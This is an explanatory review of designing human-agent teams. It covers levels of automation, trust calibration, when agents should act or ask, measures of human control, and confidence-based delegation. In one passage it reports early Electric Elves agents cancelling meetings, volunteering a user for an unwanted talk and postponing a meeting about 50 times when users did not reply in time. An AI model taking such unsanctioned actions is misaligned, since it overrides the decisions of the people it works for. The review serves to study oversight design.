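# Designing human-agent teams: how information sharing, explanation and delegation affect human control

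## Human-agent teams and what it means to keep control of one

A human-agent team is made up of one or more people and one or more AI agents that depend on each other's work to complete a shared task. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes people and agents in these teams as pursuing shared goals, dividing responsibilities, and continually coordinating and negotiating. It reviews 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024, so the field is older than today's language models. Much of its vocabulary is even older and comes from research on chemical plants, cockpits and undersea robots.

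Control means the person's ability to know what the agent is doing, to change or stop it in time, and to make the decisions they want to make themselves. Someone can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. For example, a person who reads a complete log every evening knows what the agent did, but learns it too late to stop it.

### An agent that cleans up customer records

A hypothetical wholesaler has 40,000 customer records. Years of hurried typing have left duplicates, outdated addresses and phone numbers in half a dozen formats. An operations manager asks an agent to clean up the records and gives it access to them, the billing system and the company's email. The agent can compare every record with every other in minutes, which the manager can't do. She knows that two branches of one freight firm have separate accounts because they pay separately, but the database doesn't record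 this.

Whoever designs this arrangement has to decide when the agent informs or consults her. When it finds the two freight accounts, the agent could merge them and mention it in a summary, or it could stop and ask whether they belong together. Asking would be a clarification request, because the agent lacks information or a preference that the task needs. In a permission prompt, the agent already knows what it intends to do and asks her to approve that one action. The designer can also plan checkpoints, such as a review after the first 200 merges, and allow interruptions, in which she stops or corrects the agent while it is working. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma with an assistant that manages someone's calendar. The assistant is useless if it constantly asks for confirmation, but if it acts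 too independently, it violates its user's expectations. The paper adds that handing a decision to a person achieves nothing if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

The agent could also explain itself by attaching a one-line reason to each merge ("same tax number"), giving a confidence score, or showing a trace, which is a record of its steps and reasons. Transparency is the extent to which the interface shows the agent's state, reasons, plans and uncertainty, and researchers have a model that grades it in levels.

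The remaining decision is what the agent may do alone and how that changes. Delegation means handing over a subtask along with the authority to make some of its decisions, and autonomy is the range of actions the agent may take without asking first. The manager might auto-approve phone format changes from the first day and merges after a good month, but never deletions. Research offers less guidance on how to extend autonomy over time. Wang and colleagues found that studies concentrate on roles and coordination, while few follow how a team forms or improves over the long run.

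### Levels of automation, and four functions to apply them to

The classic scale for how much a machine does alone has ten levels, from full human control to full computer control. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and manipulator arms from a distance. If the task is merging duplicates, at level 1 the manager finds and merges them herself. At level 2 the computer offers her all the possible options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it merges if she approves, which is how the permission prompt works. At level 6 it merges unless she vetoes within a set time. At level 7 it merges and then tells her, at level 8 it tells her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it decides she should be told. At level 10 it merges without involving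 her at all.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of her silence. If she is at lunch, a level 5 agent waits for her approval, while a level 6 agent merges without it.

A single number leaves out a lot, though, because "cleaning up the records" involves several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each can have its own level. Two versions of the clean-up agent show how much these levels can differ.

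| Function | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The agent reads all 40,000 records and the billing history | The manager picks out the records to work on |
| Analysing it | The agent scores every pair for the chance that both are one customer | The manager compares the records by eye and lists the duplicates |
| Deciding | The manager chooses which pairs to merge | The agent chooses which address and payment terms survive each merge |
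| Acting | The manager makes the change | The agent rewrites the record in every system at once |

Version A is highly automated in the first two functions and barely in the last two, and version B is the reverse. Both would score near the middle of a single overall scale, but the manager's control is very different in each. In version B she sees all the raw material but learns only afterwards that a customer's payment terms have been lost. In version A no merge happens without her, but she never sees a duplicate that the agent's scoring missed. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out that in research teams, whoever controls which options and evidence come up for decision can shape the outcome without having the right to approve it.

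*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies research review by an expert committee, reports that some critics reject levels of automation as unscientific and fixated on a static division of labour. They also complain that the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley replied that the levels can change from moment to moment and give researchers a systematic way to test how automation affects people. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that human control and computer automation belong on separate axes, because a single line from one to the other wrongly implies that more of one must mean less of the other. An airbag is highly automated and leaves the person no control, because there is no time for any. A surgical robot is also highly automated, but it gives the surgeon finer control of the incision than a bare hand would. Shneiderman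 notes that Sheridan himself expressed surprise in 2000 at how seriously people had taken the levels.

Despite this criticism, the scale still describes who does what in one function, but it does not measure control. Shneiderman's second axis, however, implies only that high automation and high control can go together, and the experiments suggest that designers have to work to achieve both. The National Academies committee summarised simulator studies in which researchers systematically varied the level of automation. People understood the situation better at intermediate levels than under full automation, though generally not well enough to make up for being less involved in the work. Their understanding suffered most when the machine handled a function from data gathering through to action, as an agent may do when told to "clean up the database".

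The level of automation can also change during the work. In adaptive automation the system sets the level, and in adaptable automation the person does. The committee cites a 2021 review by Calhoun, who found that studies comparing the two mostly favoured adaptable automation on workload, task performance and preference. She also warned that there were few such studies. One drawback of adaptable automation is that the manager in the example may have no time to change the settings in a busy week.

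### What the two sides need from each other

Levels and functions divide the work, but the divided parts still depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues built their method, coactive design, around this dependence. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they identify three things that each party needs from the other while both are working.

Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, knowledge and intentions. The manager can see that the agent has reached the freight companies and treats a shared tax number as proof of identity. Predictability means that each can foresee the other's behaviour well enough to plan around it. If she knows the agent never merges accounts with different payment terms, she can work on something else. Directability means that each can steer the other. Halfway through the job, she can tell the agent to leave the freight companies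 alone, and it complies from then on. The agent can also steer her, for example by asking her to look up a contract it cannot open. Published design guidelines for AI products contain similar advice about feedback and correction.

These requirements are closely tied to control. She needs observability to know what is happening, directability to change it, and predictability to look away safely. A system can easily meet one requirement but not another, for example by providing a perfect live log but no pause button. In Shneiderman's account, the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that suffered two fatal crashes, lacked both observability and directability. The designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail. The user manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in switching to manual override.

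Even if the manager can observe and direct an agent, she cannot check everything it does, or there would be no point in having it, so she has to trust it to some degree. In the standard account, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), trust guides people's reliance on a machine when it is too complex for them to understand completely. Misplaced trust can lead to misuse, where people rely on automation when they should not, or to disuse, where they reject automation that would have done the job. Calibrated trust avoids both. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) defines it as trust that corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

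Exact calibration is an ideal, and trust should match the agent's reliability at each task rather than overall. Suppose the agent gets 999 in 1,000 phone formats right but only 9 in 10 merges. Rechecking every phone number would be disuse. If a month of flawless phone numbers leads the manager to approve merges without checking them, that is overreliance, because she accepts the agent's output even when it is wrong. Mirsky and colleagues therefore treat appropriate reliance as the design goal and warn against trying to maximize acceptance. But nobody can tell whether trust is calibrated without knowing the error rate, and in this example someone has to audit a sample of merges by hand to find it.

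### Bainbridge's argument about what automation leaves behind

Auditing by hand takes skill, and so does stepping in when the agent fails. Bainbridge (1983), writing about process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation erodes this skill. Designers who see the human operator as unreliable try to automate as much of the operator's work as they can. The operator is left to watch the machine and to do whatever the designers could not automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that probably includes the hardest ones.

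Both kinds of task left to the operator are more difficult than they look. The hard tasks require the operator to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. But skills fade when people do not use them. Knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through practice with feedback, and people recall it less readily the less often they need it. Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would not have. An operator who takes over also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator summoned by an alarm does not have that time.

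Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that monitoring a computer's decisions is an impossible task if the computer was installed because it decides better than the operator, who then has no basis for judging those decisions. She recommended that the machine decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient, and that its failures be obvious. She suspected that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training.

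Bainbridge drew this argument from scattered studies and plant experience and did not test it as a whole, but later work supports a good part of it. The National Academies committee quotes Onnasch and colleagues (2014) on the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves joint performance while everything works but increases dependence, which can make performance worse when something fails. The urgency mostly does not carry over to an agent that edits records, because a database, unlike a nuclear reactor, can wait while the manager thinks. The fading skill and wandering attention carry over well. After a year in which the agent does all the merging, the manager will have handled few duplicates herself and will be slower to remember why the freight firm has two accounts, yet the duplicates the agent sends her will be the ones it could not resolve.

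### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether designers should address these problems by making the agent more like a colleague. Shneiderman thinks they should not. He writes that "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and the last phrase is aimed at Johnson and colleagues. He argues that designers who imitate a human partner overlook what computers do differently and better, such as advanced sensors and information-dense displays. He also argues that people who operate a device think of its results as theirs, and that clear human responsibility encourages designers to support human skill and invention. In his view, the clean-up agent should look like a powerful instrument with good controls and an audit trail.

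Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, defend the idea of treating a machine as a teammate. They compare two machines to which a pilot might entrust his life. He readily accepts an autopilot because its function is rigid and he can easily verify it. But he would balk at a mission in which an autonomous drone replaced his trusted wingman. He would want to know whether the drone will help when he needs it and whether it understands the threats as he does. Lyons and colleagues argue that when people cannot predict a machine's actions precisely, they need some idea of its goals and abilities, which they can readily form by drawing on their habits of cooperating with other people. A machine can benefit from those habits if it communicates its intent and shares an understanding of the task.

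Neither side bases its argument on a direct comparison of the two designs. Lyons and colleagues do cite an experiment by Chien and colleagues (2020), in which participants complied twice as often with a drone route planner when they saw the reason for a proposed route change. This shows that giving reasons can increase compliance, but not that it improves control, since people who comply more will also follow more bad advice unless the reasons help them tell it from good advice.

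Which side is right depends on how predictable the agent is. If the manager can foresee what it will do, she can treat it as an instrument and gains little if it acts like a companion. An agent that works out its own route through 40,000 records is harder to predict, so she needs to know what it is trying to achieve. Lyons and colleagues seem right about that. But an agent can state its intentions without posing as a colleague, and the manager is still accountable when an invoice goes to the wrong branch. The word "team" is harmless as long as it means only that the manager's work and the agent's depend on each other.

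### Four measures of control

Lawmakers have begun to require this kind of control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to overreliance, override their output and stop them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those that are high-risk because of their use and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

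The clean-up agent would probably not count as high-risk. A company that wanted to know whether its manager really has such abilities would need to measure them all the same, and researchers can do so in at least four ways:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops.
- Time to intervene runs from the agent's wrong step to the moment when the person stops or corrects it.
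- The share of decisions is the proportion of the decisions in a task that the person makes, as opposed to the agent.
- Perceived control is how much control the person reports having, usually as a rating on a questionnaire.

A manager's share of decisions can fall while her catch rate rises. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 merges, of which 40 are wrong (the numbers are made up). In one design, the manager gets a permission prompt for every merge. She makes all 1,000 decisions but soon starts clicking through the prompts and stops only 10 of the wrong merges, so her share of decisions is 100% and her catch rate is 25%. In a second design, the agent carries out 900 clear cases alone and sends her the 100 doubtful ones, with both records side by side. If those 100 include 36 of the wrong merges and she stops 30, her share of decisions is 10% and her catch rate is 75%.

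The share of decisions is the easiest of the four to inflate. Zheng and colleagues count an approval only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and really override the recommendation. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming a formality, and the person may take the blame for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. A raw count also gives choosing a phone number's format the same weight as deleting a customer, though most managers would gladly give up the first decision to keep the second.

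Catch rate also means little without the share of correct actions that the manager blocked, because she could catch all 40 errors by rejecting every merge, and no work would get done. Time to intervene misleads when evaluators average it only over the errors that somebody noticed. In the first design, the manager stops 10 wrong merges at the prompt, before they take effect, so the average delay is zero even though the other 30 stand until a customer complains about an invoice.

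Perceived control can differ from all the other kinds of control. The manager with 1,000 prompts may feel firmly in charge because nothing happens without her click, or she may feel that the agent is running her day. Her rating would not measure how many wrong merges got past her. Perceived control still matters because it affects how people use the system. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

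## Models of when an agent should act, ask or stay silent

The manager with 40,000 customer records wants an agent that asks her about the two freight accounts but not about phone formats. An agent can use decision theory to choose when to ask. It assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights the values by their probabilities and picks the option with the best average. Researchers can use such a model to show that a rule is bad without running an experiment, but they can't use it to show that people behave as the model assumes.

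### Two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) is the usual starting point. It describes LookOut, a test system that worked on top of Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted an appointment, or open the calendar and fill one in.

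Acting, asking and staying silent each have one utility if the user wants the action and another if she doesn't, which gives six utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The values below are made up, but they follow the order that Horvitz considers typical. Asking is better than an unwanted action and slightly worse than a wanted one.

| Option | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
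| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If p is the probability that she wants the appointment, the expected utility of an option is p times its first value plus (1 − p) times its second. That gives p for acting, 0.7 + 0.2p for asking and 0.9 − 0.5p for doing nothing. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when p is about 29%, and asking and acting are equally good when p is 87.5%. So LookOut should do nothing below 29%, ask between the two thresholds and act above 87.5%. If it could not ask, it should do nothing below 60% and act above it.

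The same calculation works for any values. If the bolder of two options is worse by L when she doesn't want the service and better by G when she does, the threshold between them is L / (L + G).

Horvitz stresses that these values change with the person's attention. If the user is busy and any question is worth 0.2 less, asking is best only between 57% and 62.5%. LookOut would stay silent in many cases where it used to ask, but it would also act alone in many others, including all those between 62.5% and 87.5%. A designer who only wanted to spare a busy person some questions might not expect that. In practice, an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the upper threshold again.

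LookOut had other ways to avoid a bad interruption. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people took longer to finish with them. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the clean-up agent could mark two accounts as possible duplicates without merging them. LookOut's users could also set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz does not report testing whether the thresholds suited users.

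### A reviewer who misses errors

In a permission prompt, the agent is already set to act, so only the upper threshold matters. Suppose a wrong merge takes 20 minutes to repair and a question takes the manager 1 minute to answer. If p is the chance that the merge is wrong, merging without asking leads to an average of 20p minutes of repair. If she catches every error, asking takes 1 minute, so it saves time on average when p is above 5%.

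With a catch rate of c, some errors get past her, and asking costs 1 + 20p(1 − c) minutes. This is less than 20p only if

p > 1 / (20c).

If the reviewer catches 50% of the agent's errors, a prompt is worthwhile only when the agent's chance of being wrong is above 10%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the rate in one of the experiments on approving agents' actions, that threshold rises to about 37%. An agent that is wrong more than a third of the time should probably not be merging records at all, so under these assumptions a prompt is hardly ever the right design. At a catch rate of 5% the threshold reaches 100%, and below that rate a prompt is never worth the minute it takes.

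A prompt that nobody reads may take only three seconds to click away, but its catch rate is zero. It can also do harm that the formula leaves out, because the log then records that a person approved the action.

In both designs from the previous section, 40 of the 1,000 merges are wrong. In the first, the manager gets a prompt for every merge and stops 10 of the wrong ones. The questions take 1,000 minutes and the remaining errors take 600, for a total of 1,600 minutes. With no prompts, the 40 errors would take 800 minutes, half as long. In the second design, she sees only the 100 doubtful merges and stops 30 wrong ones, for a total of 300 minutes. This design is better on both sides of the inequality because the merges she sees are more often wrong and she catches more of the errors among them.

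The threshold rises further if she also rejects correct merges. If she catches every error but turns down one correct merge in ten, losing 5 minutes each time, asking saves time on average only when the chance of error is above about 7%. The threshold falls when errors do more harm. If a wrong deletion wastes 2,000 minutes, then even at a catch rate of 13.6% a prompt saves time on average whenever the chance of error exceeds about 0.4%. But 86% of the wrong deletions would still go through, and a backup that made deletions easy to undo would probably protect the company better.

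### Planning for a late answer

The models described so far assume that the person answers as soon as the agent asks. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), which first appeared in 2002, deals with cases where the person doesn't. The three had built Electric Elves, a group of agents that ran around the clock for researchers at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, offer its user as a speaker and order lunch. Its hardest task was judging whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user could judge this better than Friday, but might be out of reach.

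The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask. After asking, it waited until it got an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then had Friday decide alone if it got no answer within five minutes. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Tambe's Friday, generalising too far from past cases, cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. In another case, a Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

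A fixed limit of five minutes fails because reply times depend on where the user is. Users at their desks took five minutes to reply on average, and users with a handheld device took an hour. If a reply is equally likely to come at any moment, as in the paper's calculations, 63% of users at their desks reply within five minutes but only 8% of those on the move. Friday therefore nearly always ends up deciding by itself when the user is on the move.

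Scerri and colleagues replace the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. They write the failed rule as H(5)A, which gives the human five minutes before the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step, D, that gains time by changing the arrangement with everyone else, for example by postponing the meeting for 15 minutes. In the strategy HDHA, Friday asks the human, postpones the meeting, keeps waiting for an answer and decides only if none comes.

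The value of a strategy is the quality of the decision minus the cost of waiting for it, averaged over the times at which an answer might come. For "ask, and decide alone at time T", it is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + (chance of no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)].

Here P(t) describes how likely an answer is at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t.

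It follows that the agent should take the decision back once the expected harm from further waiting outweighs the benefit of the person's better judgement. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and an answer is equally likely at any moment, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. Gaining extra time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because someone about to reply doesn't need it and someone out of reach won't use it. Some of the paper's estimates for Electric Elves show that no strategy is best in every situation.

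| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative numbers come from an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they are not measurements. The other columns are more informative. They show that asking first is worth a lot when the user is in the office and nothing when the user is away from a large meeting.

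The final version of Friday computed the best next step for each combination of time, place and previous delays. It monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and, according to Scerri and colleagues, never repeated any of the four mistakes. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the ten users belonged to the designers' research group and there was no comparison group. The designers had also given a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, which alone rules out another run of 50 postponements. Some users began coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late.

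With the freight accounts, the agent can leave its question open and work on other records, because two unmerged records do about as much harm on Thursday as on Wednesday. If invoices go out at midnight, though, waiting past then does much more harm, so before it asks, the agent needs a plan for what to do if no one has answered by midnight. Holding back the two invoices may be better than guessing.

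### Several agents that share one person

The calculations for Electric Elves treat each decision in isolation, a limit that Scerri and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who runs several agents gets questions from all of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

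In this model, each task has its own agent and lacks one piece of information. In each short time period, an agent can either search the records for the missing information or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question at a time. While the question waits, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. A central controller makes all these choices to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, notifications and answers.

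Searching gets less promising each time it fails, because every failure makes it more likely that the information isn't in the records. Let r be the chance that it is there and s the chance that one search finds it if so. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

r·s(1 − s)ᵏ / [1 − r + r(1 − s)ᵏ].

With r at 60% and s at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure, 8% after three and about 2% after five, so the agent only needs to count its failures to know when to stop.

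The agent needs two limits on its searching, one before it asks and one after. In the paper's numerical example, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1. An agent with no other work asks at once if the penalty for a notification is 1.5 or less, and after three failed searches if it is 8. Once it has asked, it searches up to a fifth failure whenever the person is away. The size of the notification penalty doesn't affect this second limit, because the agent has already incurred it.

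Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask a person a question before searching for the answer itself. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finding the answer in a single search, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay, each notification and each answer carries a penalty of 1, and each search a penalty of 0.1. If the agent has nothing else to do, the average total penalty is 3.10 for searching first and 3.30 for asking first, so it should search. If it also has one unit of other work, the penalties are 3.60 and 3.55, so it should ask.

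The reason is that the agent can't do the other work while it searches, but it can while the person answers. The chance that she answers rises from 50% to 75%. The gain in this example is tiny, and the order reverses only if the chance that the records hold the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. The increase in her workload is more general. When the paper's calculations allow repeated searches, an extra unit of work increases the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings. Allowing agents to withdraw questions can have the same effect, because they can then ask early without giving up the search. A low number of questions therefore isn't a good sign in itself.

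### Why each agent's own ranking fails

Someone still has to choose which question the person answers first. A small counterexample shows that no score based on each question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone can always put the right question first.

Suppose that three of a manager's agents need information and she is always available. Agent A's task is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, but a search has a 75% chance of answering its question. Agent B has a delay cost of 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance of answering its question. Agent C has a delay cost of 0.5 per period, and only the manager knows the answer. If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, because the total expected cost is then 6.10, compared with 6.14 if she answers B first. If C is also waiting, she should answer B first, because the total is then 7.36, compared with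 7.65 if she answers A first.

A and B haven't changed. But if she starts with A, B and C will probably both still need her afterwards, whereas if she starts with B while A searches, there is a 75% chance that only C will. If each agent computes its score from its own task, the scores for A and B can't reflect C.

Finding the best plan for all tasks together quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. They define the pairwise price of shared attention as the cost of two tasks that share a person, minus their costs if each had its own person. Suppose that the manager is available half the time, and that two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period cannot continue without her. The task with the lower cost goes second and waits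 two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the future cost of each possible plan by adding up the single-task costs and the pairwise prices. In every period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost.

The policy is optimal while at most two tasks still lack information. Once no search can succeed, it does at most twice as badly as the optimal plan. Usually, though, searches may still succeed, and for this situation Wang and colleagues offer only a test for individual cases, which takes about as much computation as finding the optimal plan. Comparing questions in pairs can also hide a bottleneck. If the person has time for any two questions but not for ten, the penalty calculated for every pair may be zero until it is too late. To guard against this, the policy has the person answer a question now whenever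 it estimates that answering now and answering later are equally good.

They then computed the exact costs of several policies in 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks each. The table shows how far each policy's cost was above the optimal cost.

| Policy | Average excess cost | Largest excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each agent plans as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 21.0% |
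| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

Most of the improvement comes from weighing searches against questions, which the policy in the second row already does. The pairwise prices save only a further 1.1% on average, but the saving grows with the number of tasks and reached 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. Always asking does fairly well when the person is always available, with an average excess of 6.3%, but badly when she is available only a quarter of the time, with an excess of 60.1%.

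In a case study, language-model agents had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit that their instructions did not mention. A search returned six documents, including drafts and outdated versions, and the agent had to judge whether one of them established the limit. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tying with two other policies in one of them.

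Its clearest advantage came when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive. In that setting it saved 11.2% compared with agents that planned separately, by searching 3.6 times on average when those agents never searched. The saving varied widely across the ten cases (the standard deviation was 27.2%), but the average is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts.

In the case study, the agents correctly recognised all 91 searches that had found the limit and rejected all 276 that had not. This confirms that the coordination rule works with agents that read real text, at least when the documents are clear enough. The study did not test the rule with people, because a script that returned the correct answer took the person's place.

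### What the models assume

All three models need probabilities that a designer has to estimate. Suppose the clean-up agent estimates its chance of error at 3% when it is 10%. With the costs used above and a perfect reviewer, it will merge without asking and lose 2 minutes on average, instead of the 1 minute it would lose by asking. Wang and colleagues tested their policy with wrong inputs. Its average excess cost stayed below 0.8%, but rose to about 10% in the worst individual case. When the policy underestimated the person's availability, agents that planned separately did better on average.

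Mirsky and colleagues see transfer-of-control strategies as a way to govern when today's agents act, ask and return control, but they warn that guarantees proved for a model may fail when an agent misreads an instruction or a tool has an unexpected effect. A wrong probability doesn't change the agent's list of options, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may not realize it has anything to ask.

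The models of late answers and shared attention also assume that the person's answers are correct. That is reasonable for some clarification requests, since the manager knows why the freight firm has two accounts and any answer she gives will probably be right. It is much less reasonable for permission prompts, where she has to find an error in someone else's work. The shared-attention model counts the time she spends on questions but assumes they don't affect her concentration, so her fortieth answer is as good as her first. If more questions make her careless, following the finding that busy agents should ask earlier could backfire. None of these models covers how often an agent should stop for confirmation during one long task, but a separate model, tested with people, does.

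The assumption that matters most for control is what the objective includes. Horvitz's utilities could in principle include anything a user cares about, but the shared-attention model counts only delay and effort. In that model, it makes no difference whether the manager decides something herself or the agent finds the answer in an old file. If the agent withdraws its question because last year's order shows which delivery time she chose, this counts as a success in the model, even though she may have wanted a different time this year.

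A designer could add a value for the user's wish to decide. If a merge has a 1% chance of being wrong, a perfect review saves 0.2 minutes on average and takes 1 minute, so the agent should ask only if deciding is worth more than 0.8 minutes to her. People would struggle to name such a figure. Using one would also allow the agent to act without asking whenever the harm from a delay outweighed the value given to her wish.

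Users of Electric Elves could forbid Friday to act alone in situations they specified, and some barred it from moving any meeting to lunchtime. The program then looked for the best strategy that never broke these rules, even if breaking one would have led to a much better result. Mirsky and colleagues likewise say that an agent with more autonomy should still respect the limits its user has chosen.

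Such limits can cause delays. An agent that may never delete a customer's record without the manager's approval has to wait if she is on holiday, and waiting indefinitely was the worst strategy in every row of the Electric Elves estimates. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also decide what happens in the meantime, for example that the agent leaves the record unchanged or that a deputy can decide in her place.

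## Rules for choosing what to delegate and for widening it with experience

A manager who forbids the agent to merge accounts without her approval will probably want to relax that rule after a few good months. Designers have proposed letting the agent do more as its own confidence rises, as the user approves more of its actions, or as the user becomes more comfortable with it. Confidence, approvals and comfort can all increase while the agent's error rate stays the same.

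### Suggesting first, acting later

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, described software that watches a user work for weeks or months and offers to take over what she does repeatedly. They built one agent for email and one for a calendar. Each time the user files a message or answers an invitation, the agent stores the situation and what she did. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored ones, for example the closest five, and predicts her action from what she did then.

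The agent also computes its confidence in the prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1:

confidence = [1 − (d₁ / n₁) / (d₂ / n₂)] × n / N

N is the number of stored situations it compares, and n is how many of them are close enough to count. Of those, n₁ led to the predicted action and n₂ to a different one. d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest situation of each kind. A negative result counts as 0.

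Suppose a meeting invitation arrives and four of the five stored situations are close enough. The user accepted three of those invitations, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and declined one at a distance of 0.4. The agent's confidence that she will accept is [1 − (0.2/3) / (0.4/1)] × 4/5, or about 0.67.

The user sets a "tell-me" threshold and a higher "do-it" threshold. Between the two, the agent suggests the action. Above the "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report that she can read at any time. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the agent would suggest accepting the invitation. She can set different thresholds for each kind of action, with a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are harder to reverse.

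LookOut had the same three options, but Horvitz calculated its thresholds from the value of each outcome, whereas Maes and Kozierok's user sets them by looking at a chart of the agent's past predictions. Delegation can grow without her changing the thresholds, because the agent's confidence rises as it collects examples. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014) applies the same idea to an agent that learns from demonstrations. The agent asks its teacher for a demonstration whenever its confidence is low, which raises its confidence in similar situations, until it can do the whole task without help.

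Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months of meeting problems. The agents became more confident in their correct predictions and had low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. However, Maes and Kozierok used simulated users, and expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the agents' learning.

The formula measures how closely a situation resembles earlier ones and how consistently the user acted in them. Five close examples with the same action are enough for a confidence of 1 if the memory contains no other action. Agents built on language models estimate their confidence differently, but their estimates can be just as misleading. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools that verify an answer keep an agent's confidence realistic, while tools that gather evidence make the agent systematically overconfident because their results are noisy. Extra training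 reduced the problem. Without it, far more than one in ten of the actions that pass a "do-it" threshold of 0.9 may be wrong.

### Shneiderman's objection

Shneiderman, who also argued against computer teammates, objected to agents of this kind long before language models. In two public debates, presented in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) argued over whether users should delegate to software at all. Shneiderman wanted people to understand what is on the screen, predict what the system will do and feel in control, so that they would take responsibility for the result. He would rather show someone thousands of items in an orderly display than have an agent choose for them.

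For example, Alan Wexelblat photographed the speakers at one of the debates with Shneiderman's camera, but almost all the pictures were useless because the camera had automatically focused on a poster behind the stage. Wexelblat didn't know that he had to place his subject in a narrow area at the centre. Shneiderman thought that he, Wexelblat and the manufacturer might each be partly responsible.

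An agent that learns is harder to predict than a camera because its behavior can change without the user changing any setting. On Monday it might suggest filing a message, and on Thursday, after two more examples, it might file a similar one without asking.

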